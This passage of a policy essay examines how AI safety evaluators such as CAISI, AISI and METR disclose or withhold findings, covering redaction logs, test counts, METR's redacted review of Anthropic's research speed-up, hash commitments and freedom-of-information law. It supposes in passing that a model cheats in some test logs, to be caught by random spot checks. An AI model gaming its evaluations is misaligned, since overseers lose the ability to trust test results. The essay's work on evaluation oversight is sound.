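Critics fear that findings will be altered or muted, and the treatment of Collin Burns gives them some reason to. The White House removed Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job of CAISI director. Transformer says people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A successor could reasonably conclude that the job depends on the president's view of particular companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated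 Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

The same article, carried by ABC News, compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. If it softened a bad result, a consumer group could buy the same car and crash it again. Nobody can do that with an unreleased AI model, so political pressure on CAISI would be much harder to detect.

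The concern that CAISI's findings will be withheld is better supported than the concern that they will be altered. The government ordered a pause in publication, but neither article gives an example of anyone altering a finding. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a legal basis, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or Defense, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to close, but wouldn't guarantee publication unless Congress also required it.

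### Written reasons for each redaction

Evaluators can start by printing a list of what they cut and why at the back of every report. One entry might read: "We cut four pages of prompts at the request of our own staff because they could work on other models. We will review this on 1 June." American courts have required something similar since the 1973 ruling in *Vaughn v. Rosen*. In freedom-of-information cases, agencies describe each document they withhold and name the legal ground.

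The entry should name who asked for the cut, because a developer and an intelligence agency have different motives. It should also give the rough length of the cut, so that readers know how much is missing.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this standard. It covers five redactions, each with a reason in a footnote, and gives METR's opinion of them.

A list of redactions can miss evidence that was never in the draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. Yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. An evaluator should therefore list all unpublished evidence that its conclusions depend on,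 including evidence that never appeared in a draft.

### A public count, with equal rules for foreign and domestic models

Once a year, the evaluator should publish how many models it tested, how many it reported on, how many reports it withheld and how many it was still working on. The last three numbers must add up to the first. This would let outsiders see how often officials withhold reports, though it wouldn't stop officials from withholding them.

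The count should also show whether the evaluator treats foreign and domestic models alike. Simply comparing the share of each that it reports on can mislead. Suppose an evaluator reports on 80 percent of open-weight models and 20 percent of closed ones, wherever they come from. If more of the foreign models have open weights, it will report on a larger share of foreign models even though it ignores origin.

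| | Foreign models reported | Domestic models reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Closed | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 17 of 25 (68%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The evaluator applied the same rule to everyone, but the bottom row looks like strong evidence of favouritism because most of the foreign models were open and most of the domestic ones were closed. If the evaluator had reported on all the open foreign models and none of the open domestic ones, the first row would have shown the favouritism. CAISI's critics and defenders can't make this comparison because the agency doesn't publish the numbers.

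The evaluator should apply the same deadlines and grounds for withholding findings wherever a model comes from, even if the results differ. If it wants to treat open models differently, it should say so in advance.

Figures on withheld findings can reveal a company's identity when a category is very small. If only one foreign company offered a closed model that year, "one closed foreign model withheld" would identify that company, so the evaluator might have to combine two years' figures. The evaluator also needs to define what counts as a test, or it could improve its record by counting every minor rerun as a published evaluation.

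Outsiders can partly check AISI's count of its tests against what developers say. If developers mention twelve AISI tests from one year in their model cards, but AISI's count for that year is ten, someone should ask about the other two.

### Confirmation by a second state evaluator

A second government's evaluator can confirm a finding without publishing the evidence, as the NCSC did with the American encryption warning. The evaluator should state whether it read a summary, examined the logs, reran the test or wrote its own prompts.

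Suppose two evaluators each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling a harmless model dangerous. If they work independently, the chance that both make the mistake is 1 percent. If the second evaluator only reruns the first one's test, a fault in the test's simulated network will probably mislead both, so the chance that both are wrong stays near 10 percent.

Allies may also hesitate to contradict each other for fear of losing access to each other's work. Their agreement would be more convincing if they sometimes disagreed publicly.

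### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can read the full report, including the withheld parts, and tell the public whether the redactions change the conclusions. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports in this way since 2025. For an early review, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence from the company (METR, 2025).

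In 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The dispute over publishing the results was much like disputes over findings about hacking or weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

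METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

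For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR said that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

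METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Without this caveat, readers would probably have assumed that the hidden evidence settled the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that its full case was stronger than its public one, and urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

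METR's statement was informative partly because METR doesn't make the same statement every time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

METR wrote the November assessment, so it was commenting on cuts to its own work. It acted more like an outside reviewer in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it compared the public and private versions of a report Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

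The public version said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but it hid how close the company was to a factor of two. Readers of the public version could not have noticed this, because there was no blacked-out passage to ask about.

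Anthropic defends this system in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argues that some information should be withheld because it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and reasoning. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that expert judgement can replace public evidence. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, before the November assessment. She argues that the science of whether people could lose control of AI has no settled methods, so an auditor has little to verify against. Her objection is weaker for a hacking test, where a referee can read the logs and see whether the model got into the payroll machine, than for predictions about what criminals would do with the same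 model.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has close social ties to AI companies and works in a building that hosts some of their staff, and it has disclosed both facts. Gyges also considers METR too small and notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's criticism of the August report shows that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but it could only report the November redactions and had no power to reverse them.

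British MPs then asked to see more than the public could. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he requested the full text or an explanation of every cut. Anthropic's Pip White refused to provide the text on 4 December and gave one general reason for all the cuts, that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish evidence did not justify keeping it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

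Byrne's argument is sound in principle, though the company would need to know who will read the copy and how the committee will store it. Anthropic's reason is also hard to judge from outside, because slowing down rival developers helps its business and may make the world safer.

A state evaluator should give its referee better terms than METR had. Someone other than the evaluator should choose the referee. The referee should see every draft and log and be free to publish a verdict without the evaluator's approval. In that verdict, the referee should state whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether the conclusions depend on hidden material, and whether the public version gives a different impression from the private one. An allied evaluator or the appeals panel could serve as referee. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could also do it, since its members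 already read secret material and mark the cuts in their published reports with asterisks.

### How a hash commitment works

The referee's verdict is useful only if the evaluator can't later swap the report for another. A hash commitment prevents this. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can reconstruct a file from its code or find two files with the same code.

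1. The evaluator saves the complete report, with nothing removed.
2. It generates 256 random bits and adds them to the front of the file.
3. It runs the combined file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which gives a code of 64 letters and digits.
4. It publishes the code somewhere it can't later alter, such as a newspaper or another country's archive.
5. When the secrecy ends, it publishes the report and the random data. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

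The random data stops outsiders from guessing the secret text. Suppose the text is only "The model succeeded in *k* of 10 runs". Without the random data, an outsider could hash all eleven possible sentences and see which one matched the published code. Putting random data in front of the text means the outsider would also have to guess 256 random bits, which is infeasible.

An evaluator can hash each section separately so that it can open one without the others. For a report in five parts, it generates different random data *r* for each part and calculates

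*c*₁ = H(*r*₁, part 1), *c*₂ = H(*r*₂, part 2), and so on

overall code = H(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅)

where H is the hash function. On the first day it publishes only the overall code. To reveal the score in part 2 later, it publishes that part, *r*₂ and the other four codes. Readers calculate *c*₂ themselves, combine it with the rest and compare the result with the overall code. The other parts stay secret. Each needs its own random data, because if they shared it, opening one part would let people start guessing the others.

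If there are many files, the evaluator can hash their codes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one code remains. Ralph Merkle invented this structure in 1979. With 1,024 test logs, an outsider can check one log against the final code using only ten other codes instead of 1,023.

This makes spot checks practical, because once the evaluator has published the overall code, a referee can choose logs at random and the evaluator can't alter them undetected. If the model cheated in 5 percent of a large set of logs, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one such log. Two evaluators could also exchange commitments to their results before comparing them, which would prove that neither had changed its answer to match the other's.

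A commitment proves only that the text hasn't changed since the code appeared. An evaluator that ran a bad test or invented a score can commit to a false report as easily as to an honest one. It can also refuse to open the commitment, or lose the random data needed to open it, and then nobody can check the text against the code.

A dishonest evaluator could commit to two reports, one calling the model safe and the other dangerous, and later reveal whichever looked better. To prevent this, evaluators should number each test in the public count and allow only one code per number. The referee should also publish the code of the file it read, so that everyone knows the verdict concerns the same text.

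The hash function must stay secure as long as the secret lasts. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a code that supposedly committed them to a prediction of the next US presidential election. They had prepared twelve documents that named different winners but all had the same code under MD5, an old and weak hash function. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing codes from two modern functions, SHA-256 and SHA-3. Readers who distrust the NSA, which designed SHA-256, could rely on SHA-3, which came from an open international competition.

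### Courts and freedom-of-information law

Hash functions also played a part in the best-known American lawsuit over publishing encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Americans could export hash functions freely but needed a licence to export ciphers. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish the program and an accompanying paper, and it told him he needed a licence.

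Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled the following year that computer code was a form of speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government then moved responsibility for most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and Patel ruled against the new regulations too. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The court objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that they could delay a decision indefinitely and that applicants had no proper way to challenge a decision in court.

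The court then withdrew its ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 after officials said they wouldn't enforce the remaining ones against Bernstein. The lawsuit helped change policy, but it left no binding appeals court ruling, and it took eight years, much longer than an AI model stays current.

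The case also protects independent researchers like Bernstein, who wanted to publish his own work, rather than government evaluators. A researcher who independently finds a way to make a model hack could make a similar argument, although working attack instructions would be harder to defend than a cipher. But free speech law doesn't require a government to publish its own findings, and it gives government scientists little protection if they publish them. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over the profits from a book he had published without the agency's review. In 2006 it ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees write as part of their official duties.

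Freedom-of-information laws let people ask for the findings, but the exceptions cover most of what an evaluator would withhold. American agencies can refuse to release classified material, internal drafts and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, they no longer have to prove that releasing business information would substantially harm a company's competitive position. Judges can read the disputed documents in private, but they usually defer to officials on national security. An agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, which is another reason to publish the number of tests without waiting for a request. Even a successful request can yield very little, as in the lawsuit over the AI testing framework.

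The American law also covers only government records, so it doesn't apply to a report that METR or a developer keeps in its own files. If a government leaves testing to private bodies, the law won't cover the results they keep.

AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. For most commercial and national security material, officials have to consider whether the public interest favours release. They don't have to for information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. A report that AISI wrote with GCHQ's help would therefore be harder to obtain than one it wrote alone, even if both described the same test.
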